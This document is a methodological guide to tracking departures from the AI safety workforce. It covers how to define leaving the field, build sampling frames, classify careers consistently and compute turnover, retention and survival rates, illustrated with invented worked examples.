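# Designing longitudinal tracking of the AI safety workforce

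## Why departures from AI safety work are hard to count

AI safety is work to reduce serious risks from artificial intelligence, especially the risk that very capable systems cause a catastrophe, either because people misuse them or because the systems pursue aims that nobody intended. The AI safety workforce consists of the people whose main paid or funded work has this purpose, in technical research, governance or support roles. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimates that the workforce grew from a few dozen full-time people in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. Several organizations track this growth, but there is much less information about who has left, when and why.

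### The work and who pays for it

Most technical researchers work with existing AI models, testing them for dangerous abilities, studying the computations inside them (interpretability) or looking for ways to keep a model from doing harm even if its aims are bad. A smaller number do theory, which 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* describes as careful, often mathematical reasoning about systems that do not exist yet. Governance is more varied. Weronika Żurek's review of the published evidence on hiring, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), includes legal and policy research, lobbying, compliance and writing internal policies at AI companies. Support staff run the organizations, manage researchers, organize training and decide on grants.

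People in AI safety work for very different kinds of employers. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety teams inside much larger workforces. Professors at Berkeley, MIT, Cambridge and elsewhere lead academic groups. Nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research do little besides safety research. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies. Some researchers have no employer and live on grants. Żurek thinks that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, probably supplies well over half of the field's charitable funding.

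Newcomers often enter the field through training programs. BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses, and fellowships such as MATS then place people with experienced mentors for some months. Other fellowships prepare people for policy work or journalism. According to 80,000 Hours, Kairos and Constellation, two organizations that support this training, expect the programs to train about 2,000 research fellows and about 300 fellows in other kinds of work in 2026. Employers rely on the fellowships to find staff. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that they trusted direct experience of working with a candidate, or the word of a colleague who had worked with the candidate, more than credentials or publications.

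### Leaving an employer, the field or the study

An invented career shows why "leaving" needs more than one definition. Dana finishes a research fellowship in September 2022, and its organizers add her to a panel, a fixed group of people who receive the same questionnaire every October. In January 2023 she joins a nonprofit on a one-year contract, and when it ends she moves to the safety team of an AI company. This move is an employer exit, because she has left an organization, but she still does AI safety work. In October 2024 she stops answering the questionnaire, which is panel dropout, though her job hasn't changed. In June 2025 she resigns to work on fraud detection at a bank, where she still works in October 2026. Her resignation is a second employer exit and also a field exit, which means leaving AI safety work altogether for longer than a stated period. If the study sets that period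 at twelve months, researchers can confirm the field exit only in June 2026, and they then date it back to June 2025.

Dana's departures are easy to miscount. Someone who read the nonprofit's files would see that she left in January 2024 and might count that as a loss to the field. An analyst who treated silence as leaving would date her field exit to October 2024, eight months too early, and one who dropped her from the sample would never count it. The AI company would record the same resignation whether she went to the bank or to another safety team. If she had returned to safety research after eight months at the bank, she would not count as having left the field under the twelve-month rule.

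### Where personnel records fall short

An employer can calculate its annual turnover from its own records by dividing the number of people who left during the year by the average number on the payroll. A statistical office can then combine the figures from many employers. This method suits occupations in which people hold open-ended jobs at sizeable organizations, but much of the AI safety workforce does not hold such jobs.

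Many positions are temporary. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that many people in AI safety use, Zsolt Kelly Bene describes a gig economy of programs that last nine to twelve weeks or three to five months, after which a fellow must apply again for an extension, a grant, another fellowship or a job. Kelly Bene cites a group of 18 MATS fellows whom the program contacted five months after their extensions. A third were doing independent research, 22 percent were in doctoral programs, about 17 percent (three people) worked at established organizations and another 17 percent were unemployed. Only the three at established organizations would have appeared on such an organization's staff list. The group is far too small to represent fellows in general, but it gives an idea of how much a count of employees could miss.

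Fellowships and grants end without a resignation, so the end date alone does not show whether someone has left the field or is between projects. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, a 2026 map of the routes into the field, mentions "fellowship hopping", in which people take one program after another, mostly while applying for jobs that are hard to get. Lists of grant recipients would help to trace them, but funders also open and close. A notice on the same page announces the closing of the Long-Term Future Fund, which according to Kelly Bene was one of the two usual funders of MATS extensions in 2024.

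The employers are often tiny. BlueDot has a team of seven, and Żurek notes that Kairos had three employees until the spring of 2026. In a team of seven, one departure in a year means 14 percent turnover and two mean 29 percent, so neither figure is much use for judging the organization, let alone the field. Combining records from many small employers gives a larger sample but brings back the problem of Dana's first move, because each record ends when the person leaves. If two people swap jobs between nonprofits, their employers record two exits even though the field has lost nobody. Some organizations also close, which may leave a researcher with nobody to ask. Żurek writes that many new ones collapse quite quickly, though she found no solid data on how many survive.

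At the large AI companies, people can enter and leave safety work without changing employer. MATS found that these companies rely heavily on their existing engineers to build safety measures into products. An engineer who transfers to a team doing this work and later transfers back has joined and left the AI safety workforce without being hired or resigning. The employer's name is therefore a poor guide to whether someone works on safety. In a MATS survey of its alumni, three chose "working/interning on AI capabilities", which means making AI systems more powerful, to describe their current work. One was on the pretraining team at Anthropic, which carries out the first and largest stage of a model's training. Another described the job as alignment and pretraining at Anthropic, and even with that description, two careful people classifying the responses might disagree about whether the person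 was still in the field. Safety work at universities is also hard to identify because, as 80,000 Hours points out, a lot of relevant academic research is not labelled as safety research.

Some people leave AI safety before they ever hold a job in it. Żurek found that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. A reader of *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* commented that when organizations get 300 to 500 applicants for a position, some capable candidates eventually get discouraged and find work in other fields. The professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety*, who were trying to move into the field from law, policy, technology, health care and other areas, had 15 years of experience on average. A lawyer who spends a year on courses and applications and then returns to a law firm has in some sense left AI safety, but no safety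 organization has a personnel file that would show it.

One existing list reaches such people. 80,000 Hours runs what it calls a census of everyone interested in reducing risks from AI, and shares the entries with organizations that are hiring. An entry requires only a name, an email address and a LinkedIn profile or CV. This is sensible for recruitment, but someone who has lost interest in the field has little reason to update their entry, and being interested in the field is not the same as working in it. Kelly Bene could find no published totals from the census on how many people have stable jobs, temporary jobs or no job.

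### A resident who went back

An August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum discussed what happens to people after they enter AI safety. Its author had spent the summer in the Generator Residency, a three-month program for people who want to start AI safety projects. The residency took place at Constellation, a shared workspace in the San Francisco Bay Area. Another resident arrived well connected and fairly sure of making a major life change to work in the field. This person burned out quickly, moved back toward a more conventional path and stepped back from some of the AI safety work they had been doing before. The author did not think workload explained this. The resident already had trouble keeping work and private life apart, and that was harder where people talked about AI safety over lunch and went home to housemates who worked on AI.

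It is unclear how a study should record this case. The residency's organizers could list one more participant, but no employer lost anyone unless the earlier work was a paid post. The person gave up some of that work and may have continued the rest, so a researcher would need a rule for how much work keeps someone in the field and would need to follow up after about a year. The story is secondhand and comes from an unusually intense setting. The author also cites a small survey on burnout, but does not claim to know how common such cases are and allows that other high-pressure fields may produce the same pattern.

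The post's general argument is stronger than its anecdote. Programs can easily count applications, completed fellowships and job placements, and they report these numbers to their funders. A fellow who takes a job and leaves it six months later, exhausted or badly managed, still counts as a placement. The post gives other reasons why someone who enters the field might not stay, including a role that fits badly or a move to a new city that does not work for their partner. A program that stops tracking fellows once they find their first job will not learn about any of these problems.

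### What people would do with the figures

Funders probably have the most money at stake. According to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, the Coefficient Giving team that funds recruitment and training for the field has 11 staff and gave away over $150 million in 2025. 80,000 Hours has estimated the effect of one training provider, BlueDot, without turnover data. Nearly 1,000 of the 7,000 people BlueDot has reached now have full-time AI safety roles. If the courses made each of them around 10 percent more likely to join the field, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. 80,000 Hours acknowledges in a note that a full estimate would need to account for alumni who eventually leave.

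The amount of work the field gets from each person could depend heavily on the exit rate, which is the number of exits per person per year among those who could still leave. At a hypothetical constant rate of 10 percent a year, people stay ten years on average, so 100 careers amount to 1,000 years of work, compared with four years each and 400 in total at 25 percent. A funder who knew which rate was closer to the truth could decide whether the next grant should train another group of fellows or give people already in the field two or three years of secure funding.

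If a program's alumni tend to leave in the months after the stipend ends, the program might admit fewer fellows and support each for longer. An employer whose former staff mostly complained of poor supervision could hire a research manager before raising salaries. Tracking data would matter most to workers before they enter the field. For example, knowing what share of similar people had a paid safety job two years after switching could help a mid-career engineer decide whether to resign or ask for a year's leave.

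A low exit rate is not necessarily good. Kelly Bene suspects that many fellows who remain in AI safety are moving between temporary positions, and some people who leave have found work that suits them better. So a study has to record what kind of position people hold as well as whether they are still in the field.

### Ways of collecting the data

Researchers have four main ways to find out who has left. An alumni panel, which is a repeated survey of the same former program participants, shows exactly who was in the group at the start and roughly when each person left, but it misses everyone who entered by another route and gradually loses people who stop answering. A survey of workers and employers across many organizations includes people regardless of training and can cover plans to leave, but people who have already left are the least likely to receive it. Exit interviews give the fullest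 account of why someone left, but they can't be used to calculate a departure rate, and without similar interviews of people who stayed, it is hard to tell which complaints actually cause people to leave. Researchers can also use public profiles, such as LinkedIn pages and staff lists, to reconstruct the careers of people who would never fill in a questionnaire, including moves made years ago, but these profiles seldom show the reason for a move or a transfer out of safety work within the same company.

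## Deciding who is in the field and what counts as leaving

Each of these methods needs a frame (the list of people a study samples or follows) and a rule for deciding whether someone on the list still works in AI safety. Both affect the result. If 60 people left in a year (an invented number), that would be about 5 percent of a field of 1,100 but 2 percent of a field of 3,000. Published estimates of the field's size differ by even more than these two figures do.

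### How many people work in AI safety

A September 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated the workforce at about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, such as governance and advocacy. (Two half-time workers make one full-time equivalent.) The author listed 70 technical and 45 non-technical organizations, using Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool. He estimated each one's staff from its team page, LinkedIn and its published research, and called the final figures guesses.

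Readers soon found that the list included Apart Research twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in another. The author also assumed that every organization had had its current number of staff since its founding, so Google DeepMind's 30 technical safety researchers appeared in every year from 2010. A reader who knew the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this research, but the author's model gave about 50. The assumption also makes the history useless for studying turnover, because an organization that replaces 10 of its 30 researchers still has 30.

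A more serious objection came from a reader who does technical safety research at a university. He or she pointed out that the author had counted the staff of AI safety organizations, and many people who work on AI safety are not employed by one. The list also overcounted some organizations. It gave the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25 full-time equivalents, but an employee there thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. The university researcher expected the omissions to outweigh such overcounts, and the author agreed that he had measured a proxy for the size of the field.

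Ryan Kidd, the chief executive of MATS, has estimated the size of the field at 2,000 to 4,000 full-time equivalents. He mentioned the figure in passing while discussing rejected job applicants. He gave no method, so readers cannot tell how much of the difference from lower estimates comes from finding more people and how much from a wider definition.

A 2026 analysis of conference papers suggests that defining the field by a list of organizations misses a lot of safety research. The analysis used a language model to read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences accepted between 2019 and 2026, and the model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers. The analysis then searched the text of those papers for links to known safety organizations, training programs and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026,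 150 of the 954 safety papers that could be retrieved did, or 16 percent. The true share is probably higher, because the search covered only the first page and part of the acknowledgments. Counting everyone who writes a safety paper, however, would include people who aren't part of the AI safety workforce, such as a professor who publishes one paper on interpretability and nine on computer vision.

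A newer count of people, from March 2026, covers only four companies. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a reprinted Bloomberg column, reports that 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI worked full time on safety. The companies had declined to provide figures, so the columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, compared with 40 in the September 2025 count. Some of the difference may be growth, but Glass.ai also looked for a wider range of people, including fellows on temporary contracts and staff who try to keep chatbots from harming users' mental health. Anthropic still called the figure too low and said all its key teams do safety work.

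CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, faced a similar problem when it estimated the whole American AI workforce in 2026. Most earlier methods counted people by occupation or skills, which mixed people who build AI systems with people who use AI tools in other jobs. CSET's researchers trained a classifier to recognize AI development jobs in job postings, then used employee profiles to estimate how many people held such jobs. Their estimate was about 519,000, substantially lower than previous counts. A study of AI safety could likewise classify each person's job instead of relying on the employer's name.

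### Building the list and estimating who is missing

To build a sampling frame, researchers can merge staff pages, the 80,000 Hours census, author lists from safety papers, and lists of fellowship alumni and grant recipients, then remove duplicates and check what each person does. They should record which lists each person came from, because if fellowship alumni later turn out to leave more often than others, they will need to know how heavily the frame relies on alumni lists.

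A single list can be long and still miss most people. In *Tracking Career Outcomes for Postdoctoral Scholars*, Silva and colleagues (2016) traced 1,431 former postdocs from the University of California, San Francisco, through reports the university had to file for a federal training grant. The reports were convenient because the grant requires ten years of follow-up. But the researchers estimated that their sample included only 33 percent of the postdocs who left the university between 2000 and 2013. A study of AI safety based on the alumni of one fellowship would have the same weakness.

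Capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count fish, gives an estimate of how many people are missing. The biologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see how many have marks. With two lists of people, the formula for the total number N is:

N = (people on list A × people on list B) / people on both lists

Suppose that list A has 800 names from staff pages, list B has 500 names from the attendance records of a safety conference, and 250 people are on both. (These numbers, and those in the next three paragraphs, are invented.) Half of the people on list B are also on list A, so if list B is a fair sample of the field, list A covers about half the field. The estimated size of the field is then N = (800 × 500) / 250 = 1,600. The two lists contain 1,050 different people between them, which leaves about 550 who are on neither.

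The calculation assumes that people on one list are no more likely than anyone else to be on the other. This is probably false in AI safety, because someone at a well-known organization is likely to appear on a staff page and to go to conferences, while an academic in a country with few safety researchers may do neither. When the same people are more likely to be on both lists, the overlap is too large and the calculated N is too low.

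The error can be large. For example, a field of 3,000 might have 1,000 well-connected people and 2,000 others. List A has 600 of the well-connected people, list B has 400, and 240 are on both. Of the others, list A has 200, list B has 100, and 10 are on both. The totals are again 800, 500 and 250, so the formula again gives 1,600, just over half the true number. Calculating N separately for each group gives the correct 1,000 and 2,000, so it helps to split the lists by country or type of employer where possible. But the second group's figure depends on ten shared names, and if chance had produced five, the estimate for that group would be 4,000.

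Other mistakes make N too high. If the conference takes place a year after the researchers copy the staff pages, people who leave the field in between can only be on list A, and newcomers can only be on list B. Poor record linkage, or failing to recognize that two entries belong to the same person, has a similar effect. If the researchers miss 50 of the 250 matches because of nicknames or changed surnames, N rises from 1,600 to 2,000. Because so many errors are possible, capture-recapture is more useful for checking whether a frame has large gaps than for estimating the size of the field.

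### A set of career states

Universities that track the careers of biomedical PhDs have already had to agree on definitions. *Making strides in doctoral-level career outcomes reporting*, a 2025 review, describes how a group of universities with funding from the US National Institutes of Health pooled their data but could not compare them, because each had interpreted the same terms differently. *Evolution of a functional taxonomy of career pathways for biomedical trainees* (Mathur, Brandt and colleagues, 2018) presented a shared scheme with three tiers: the sector of the employer, the type of career and the specific job function. Wayne State University found that the first two tiers also worked for other disciplines, including the humanities, but that the third needed adapting.

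Stayart, Brandt and colleagues (2020), in *Applying inter-rater reliability to improve consistency in classifying PhD career outcomes*, revised the scheme and tested it. In their version, a grant administrator at the National Institutes of Health works in government, has a science-related career and does administration. Separate tiers would suit AI safety, where people at the same company may do very different work. Researchers could record each person's employer, the purpose of the work and the person's function, such as research, policy or operations. They could then use the purpose of the work to assign one of these states:

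| Career state | When to use it | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Main work in AI safety | More than half of paid or funded working time goes to reducing serious risks from AI | In the field |
| Training in AI safety | Funded fellowship or doctorate, mainly on AI safety | In the field |
| On leave | Parental or sick leave from a safety job that the person can return to | In the field |
| Reduced safety work | Previously in the field, now spends half or less of paid time on safety | No field exit yet, but reported separately |
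| Between safety posts | Paid safety work has ended and the person is looking for more | Field exit after 12 months |
| Other AI work | Any other job in AI, including making systems more capable | Field exit after 12 months |
| Outside AI | Other work or study, or retirement | Field exit after 12 months |
| Unknown | No reliable information | Counted only up to the last known date |

The twelve months run from the last day of paid or funded safety work, whatever the person does next.

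"Serious risks" needs a definition too. One reader of the September 2025 count asked whether it covered only the danger of AI systems pursuing bad aims or also the danger of people misusing them. The conference paper analysis describes the border between AI safety and research on truthfulness or fairness as inherently fuzzy, so it includes the full instructions given to the model and the model's reasoning on each paper. A career study should publish its instructions as well, but publishing the reasoning behind its decisions about named people would be unwise. A dataset on about 600 former fellows was built without a formal definition of AI safety work, which makes it hard for anyone else to repeat the classification.

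Even with a definition, some cases are difficult. When a safety researcher moves to a capabilities team at the same company, the new job's tasks, rather than the person's motives, should decide whether they have left safety work. Someone who trains more powerful models may sincerely believe that this helps a careful company stay ahead of reckless ones, but a study that accepted this reason could hardly exclude anyone at that company. When a job combines both kinds of work, coders (the people who classify the careers) can ask the person which takes more time. If they cannot find out, they should mark the case as unclear. The researchers can then calculate the exit rate twice, first counting all the unclear cases as in the field and then counting them all as out of it.

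A PhD student belongs in the field if a salary or stipend pays for a thesis mainly about AI safety. Stayart and colleagues faced a similar question about postdocs, whom the original scheme classified as in further training. This hid what they worked on, so the team had coders classify them under research or teaching and record their temporary status in another tier. An AI safety study could do the same for students and fellows. When a degree ends, the study would record the end of a temporary position and wait to see what the person does next.

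A researcher whose grant has run out counts as between safety posts at first, and as having left the field after twelve months without paid safety work, even if they did unpaid research during that time. Stayart and colleagues added a category for people looking for work to the original biomedical scheme. Before that, coders had to record these people as "unknown" even when they knew they were looking.

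Part-time workers are in the field if all their work is on AI safety, as with someone who works two days a week at a safety nonprofit and has no other job. A researcher who cuts back from five days of safety work to one and spends the other four at a software company moves to reduced safety work, and counts as a field exit only when that one day also ends. Unless the people running the study report this group separately, the field would seem to have lost nobody even if many people had cut back to one day a week.

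A government job counts if its main duties concern serious risks from AI. An official who tests new models for dangerous abilities is in the field, but a technology adviser who spends most of the week on broadband and data protection is not. Their job titles may not be enough to tell them apart. Stayart and colleagues note that a program director at a university can have very different duties from one at a consulting firm.

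A return after more than a year away counts as a field exit followed by a re-entry. Researchers should keep both events in the data, because deleting the exit would change an earlier year's exit rate whenever someone came back. The 12-month threshold is partly arbitrary, so it would be sensible to also publish results using six and 24 months.

### Checking that coders agree

Written rules are useful only if different people apply them in the same way. To find out, researchers can ask two coders to classify the same profiles without consulting each other. Here is an invented test with 100 profiles:

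| | Coder B: in the field | Coder B: out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: in the field | 75 | 8 | 83 |
| Coder A: out | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

The coders agree on 85 profiles out of 100, but some of that agreement would have happened by luck. Coder A chose "in" for 83 percent of profiles and coder B for 82 percent. If they had chosen at random at those rates, both would have said "in" for about 68 percent of the profiles (0.83 × 0.82) and "out" for about 3 percent (0.17 × 0.18), so they would have agreed on 71 percent anyway. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

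kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.711) / (1 − 0.711) ≈ 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

An agreement score of 0.48 would be a bad result for a study of departures. The coders put 17 and 18 people outside the field, but agree on only ten of them. Suppose coder A classifies everyone in the first wave, coder B classifies them again a year later, and nobody has changed jobs in between. Eight of the 83 people whom coder A placed in the field would seem to have left, a false loss of almost 10 percent in a year.

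Kappa depends on how many people are in each category. If the coders had agreed on 85 percent of profiles but each had put half the people in the field and half outside, kappa would be 0.70. Researchers should therefore publish the whole table as well as kappa.

Stayart and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that works with more than two coders, and set 0.70 as the minimum acceptable score. Six coders first classified 572 records of former PhD students. Alpha was 0.83 for the employer's sector, 0.70 for career type and 0.62 for job function, where all six coders agreed on only 36 percent of the records. The team discussed the disagreements, wrote a longer guide, and replaced five categories of faculty job with two, recording academic titles separately. Eight coders then classified 219 new records, and alpha was 0.90 for sector, 0.73 for career type and 0.69 for job function.

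The revised guide probably helped, but practice may have helped too, since five of the eight coders had taken part in the first round. The three newcomers scored only slightly lower than the others. But all eight were university staff who specialized in the careers of PhD scientists, so people without that background might do worse. Deciding whether a job counts as AI safety is also more like classifying career type than employer sector. A score of around 0.7 therefore seems a realistic aim, though coders may fall short of it when a profile says only "member of technical staff".

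The coders took an average of 1 minute 40 seconds per record. At that speed, two people could each classify a frame of 3,000 in about 84 hours, so coding everyone twice is practical. They should begin with a sample of about 100, discuss every disagreement, revise the guide and test it on new profiles before starting the full list.

In later waves, coders can look at the previous classification and change it only if they find evidence of a new job or new duties. This prevents most false exits, at the risk of missing some transfers within companies. Coders should also save the job description behind each decision, so that they can reclassify earlier waves when the guide changes to cover the new kinds of safety job that AI companies keep inventing.

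## Calculating turnover rates and sample sizes

After coders classify everyone, researchers still have to choose which rate to report, and different rates can give very different impressions of the same workforce. In *Patterns of resident health workforce turnover and retention in remote communities*, Russell, Zhao and colleagues (2017) analyzed the payroll of 53 remote clinics in northern Australia. Annual turnover among nurses and Aboriginal health practitioners was 128 percent, yet 55 percent of the people employed at the start of a year were still there twelve months later. Only 20 percent of those who had just started at a clinic stayed that long.

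### Turnover, retention and exit rates

The turnover figure, which divides the year's exits by the average number employed, can exceed 100 percent because several people may leave the same post in one year. The other two figures are retention rates:

retention rate = people in the starting group who are still there / everyone in the starting group

They differ because the starting groups differ. The 55 percent describes everyone on the payroll on a particular day, and people who stay for years are much more likely to be there that day than people who stay for weeks. A nurse who arrived in February and left in June counts as a new starter but isn't on any January 1 staff list. Published figures don't always make the starting group obvious. *Health workforce attrition as a governance and implementation capacity challenge*, which covers doctors in a South African province, uses "retention rate"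 to mean the number of staff with at least a year's service divided by the number employed a year earlier.

A turnover rate depends as much on how an exit is defined as on the formula. Russell and colleagues found turnover of 128 percent when they included moves from one remote clinic to another, and 66 percent when they counted only people who left the group of 53 clinics entirely. The distinction is similar to the one in AI safety between leaving an employer and leaving the field.

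Averaging can also create a gap between turnover rates. *Patterns of health workforce turnover and retention* (Veginadu, Russell and colleagues, 2024) reports turnover of 151 percent at 22 community-run clinics but 81 percent at the 11 organizations that ran them. Moves between clinics explain some of this, but the clinics had only slightly more exits over three years (1,690) than the organizations (1,630), although the organizations' count included some clinics that the other count left out. Both percentages are simple averages in which a tiny clinic counts as much as a large one, and the clinics with the fewest clients had turnover of 376 percent. The same could easily happen in AI safety. If a nonprofit loses two of its seven staff and a company's safety team loses seven of 93 (invented numbers), the average of the two rates is 18 percent, but only 9 percent of the people have left.

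Neither turnover nor a simple retention rate copes well with people who join a study at different times. The exit rate does, because it divides exits by the total time during which people could have left:

exit rate = number of exits / total person-years at risk

Someone whom researchers follow for six months adds half a person-year, and someone they follow for three years adds three.

### A survival curve worked by hand

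A survival curve shows the share of a group still in the field at each point after entry. It is hard to draw because researchers can't follow everyone to the end of their careers. At any date, most people have not left yet, and some have stopped answering. This is called censoring. The standard solution is the Kaplan-Meier method, which *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* (D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues, 2021) explains using an example of ten hospital patients.

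Here is an invented example with ten former fellows. Four leave the field, at 6, 12, 18 and 30 months after entry. Two enter late, so the researchers follow them for only 9 and 20 months, and another stops answering after 15 months. The other three are still in the field at 36 months, when the study ends.

| Months since entry | Still at risk | Exits | Share who stay | Retention so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
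| 6 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 = 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 12 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 = 0.875 | 0.788 |
| 18 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 = 0.833 | 0.656 |
| 30 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 = 0.750 | 0.492 |

There is a row for each exit. "Still at risk" counts the people who were in the field and under observation just before it, so the person with nine months of data is in the first row but not the second. Each figure in the last column is the share who stay multiplied by the figure above it. As a formula, with S(t) for retention at time t:

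S(t) = product, over every exit up to time t, of (1 − exits / people at risk)

Estimated three-year retention is therefore 49 percent. Counting the three people with incomplete records as having stayed would give 60 percent, and excluding them would give 43 percent (three of seven). The ten people were observed for a total of 218 months, or 18.2 person-years, with four exits, so their exit rate is 4 / 18.2 = 0.22 per person-year.

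Deleting incomplete records makes retention look too low because people who stay a long time are the most likely to have them. Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, tested this on 1,000 simulated people whose true median time to the event was 25. The Kaplan-Meier estimate was 25.1, but the median fell to 22.1 when they discarded the incomplete records.

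The method assumes that people whose records end early are as likely to leave afterwards as people who remain under observation. This is reasonable for someone who entered recently but doubtful for someone who has stopped answering, so a panel may need to correct for dropout. D'Arrigo and colleagues point out that the method also assumes that people who entered early and late in the study have the same chances of staying. Funding and the job market change quickly in AI safety, so it would be safer to draw separate curves for people who entered in different years.

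A field exit takes twelve months to confirm, so a curve that ran to the latest data would overstate retention in the most recent year. Researchers should end the analysis twelve months before the latest data.

Ten people are also far too few for a precise estimate. By the usual formula for the uncertainty of a Kaplan-Meier estimate, the 49 percent could plausibly be from 12 to 86 percent. *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies* suggests cutting a curve off where fewer than five people remain at risk. In the example, the curve would end at month 20, before the last exit.

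### People who left before the study began

Suppose 100 people enter the field together, and 20 leave in the first year, 10 in the second and 5 in the third (all invented numbers). Three-year retention is 65 percent. Researchers who build their list at the end of the first year will find only the 80 people who are still there. If they don't account for the 20 who had already left, they will report retention of 81 percent, because 65 of those 80 stay until the end of the third year.

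This is called left truncation, and finding more people who have already stayed a year does not fix it. The 81 percent is correct only as the share of people who, having completed one year, stay for two more. *Immortal-time bias in older vs younger age groups* describes landmark analysis, a method that deliberately starts counting time at a later date and produces this kind of conditional result.

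To estimate retention from entry, researchers need to follow some people from the start. In the example, the calculation is 80/100 × 70/80 × 65/70 = 0.65. The list of 80 people provides the last two fractions but not the first. If researchers also follow 50 new entrants and 40 are still in the field after a year, they can use 40/50 as the first fraction and again get 65 percent, provided that new entrants behave like earlier ones.

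*Prevalent cases in observational studies of cancer survival* explains that a person should count as at risk only once active follow-up begins. Someone who joins the study after four years in the field therefore enters the Kaplan-Meier table at year four. In a simulation by Alligon and colleagues with a true median of 25, ignoring this late entry (left truncation) gave 31.3 and adjusting for it gave 24.4. They warn that the adjusted curve can be unreliable if the table's earliest rows contain very few people, since an error there affects every later figure. An AI safety study should therefore recruit plenty of newcomers and ask everyone when they entered the field.

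A related error can make something seem to improve retention when it has no effect. Alligon and colleagues cite a study which found that actors who won an Academy Award lived almost four years longer than less successful actors. But the winners had to live long enough to win, and a reanalysis that accounted for this found no significant difference. People with a second AI safety grant would seem to stay longer than people with only one, even if the second grant had no effect, because they had to stay long enough to get it. Researchers can avoid this by counting each person as a one-grant holder until the date of the second grant.

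### Exits between two waves

Researchers who survey a panel every October may find that someone was in the field in 2026 but had left by October 2027. The person could have left at any time between the two surveys. If researchers date every such exit to the later survey, they overestimate how long these people stayed, by six months on average if exits are spread evenly over the year.

Many researchers use the midpoint of the interval instead, which would be April. The simulations in *Regression modelling of interval censored data based on the adaptive ridge procedure* (2018) show that this can bias the survival curve, and that the bias does not shrink as the sample grows from 200 to 1,000. In AI safety, exits might cluster in the weeks after a fellowship's funding runs out, and tracking more fellows would not make April the right date for them. *Statistical methods to derive efficacy estimates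 of anti-malarials* reports that the error also tends to grow with the gap between observations. It names Turnbull's algorithm as the most common way to estimate a curve from intervals instead of exact dates.

Exact dates matter less if the question is only how many people have left by the end. *Estimation of colorectal adenoma recurrence with dependent censoring* found that using midpoints can give misleading results for early dates but does not bias the final rate, as long as the reasons for incomplete records are unrelated to the outcome. An annual panel can therefore report one-year and three-year retention without exact dates. For finer estimates, the simplest solution is to ask people which month they left.

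People who leave and come back between questionnaires are harder to detect. An absence of more than twelve months should include at least one October, but a single answer of "no longer in the field" doesn't show how long the absence lasted, so researchers have to ask in the next questionnaire. *Multi-State Models for Panel Data* (Jackson, 2011) describes software that estimates how often people move between several states when researchers observe them only occasionally. The software could suit the career states in an AI safety study, though it generally assumes that a person's next move depends on their current state and not on how they got there.

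### Where people go and whether they return

A funder may want to know what share of fellows end up making AI systems more capable. Statisticians call leaving for another field or stopping paid work a competing risk, because someone who does either first can no longer leave safety work for a capabilities job.

The following invented figures describe 100 fellows. The exit numbers are high to make the arithmetic easier to see.

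| | Still in the field at start | To capabilities work | To other fields | Out of paid work | Still in the field at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 60 |
| Year 2 | 60 | 12 | 15 | 3 | 30 |

After two years, 32 percent have gone to capabilities work, 30 percent to other fields and 8 percent out of paid work, and 30 percent remain. The cumulative incidence, which is the share who have left for a particular destination by a given time, is easy to calculate here because all the records are complete. When some are not, researchers calculate it period by period:

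cumulative incidence = sum, over all periods, of (share still in the field at the start × exits to that destination / people at risk)

For capabilities work, this gives 1.00 × 20/100 + 0.60 × 12/60 = 0.32.

Treating everyone who left for another reason as an incomplete record in a Kaplan-Meier table for capabilities work overstates the share of fellows who move into it. Here, the estimate is 1 − (0.80 × 0.80) = 36 percent. Estimates calculated this way for every destination, plus the 30 percent who stayed, add up to 112 percent of the fellows. Alligon and colleagues cite a comparison among transplant patients in which this method put the five-year probability of relapse at 52 percent and the correct method put it at 32 percent.

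The number of people leaving for capabilities work fell from 20 to 12, but the yearly risk was 20 percent both times because fewer people remained. *Competing risks and the clinical community* calls this yearly risk the cause-specific hazard. It is the better measure of whether AI companies have become more attractive to safety researchers, while the cumulative incidence is better for measuring how many researchers the field has lost to them. Publishing the figures for all destinations together helps, since a low number of moves to capabilities work might only mean that people left for other reasons first.

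Some people who leave the field later return, but the ordinary Kaplan-Meier method ignores returns because it stops at a person's first exit. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, if 35 leave within three years and eight of them are back by the end, 73 percent are in the field at that point, although only 65 percent stayed throughout. Willett and Singer (1995), in *It's Déjà Vu All Over Again*, developed a method for studying teachers' careers that analyzes each period of work separately. An AI safety study could do the same and check whether people who have returned are more likely to leave again. People cannot leave the field while they are out of it, so their time away should not count toward the person-years.

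### From one year to five

If the same share of people stays each year, multi-year retention is the annual rate raised to the number of years. At 95.6 percent a year, five-year retention is 0.956⁵, or about 80 percent. The annual rate can be recovered from five-year retention by taking the fifth root, which for 0.80 is about 0.956.

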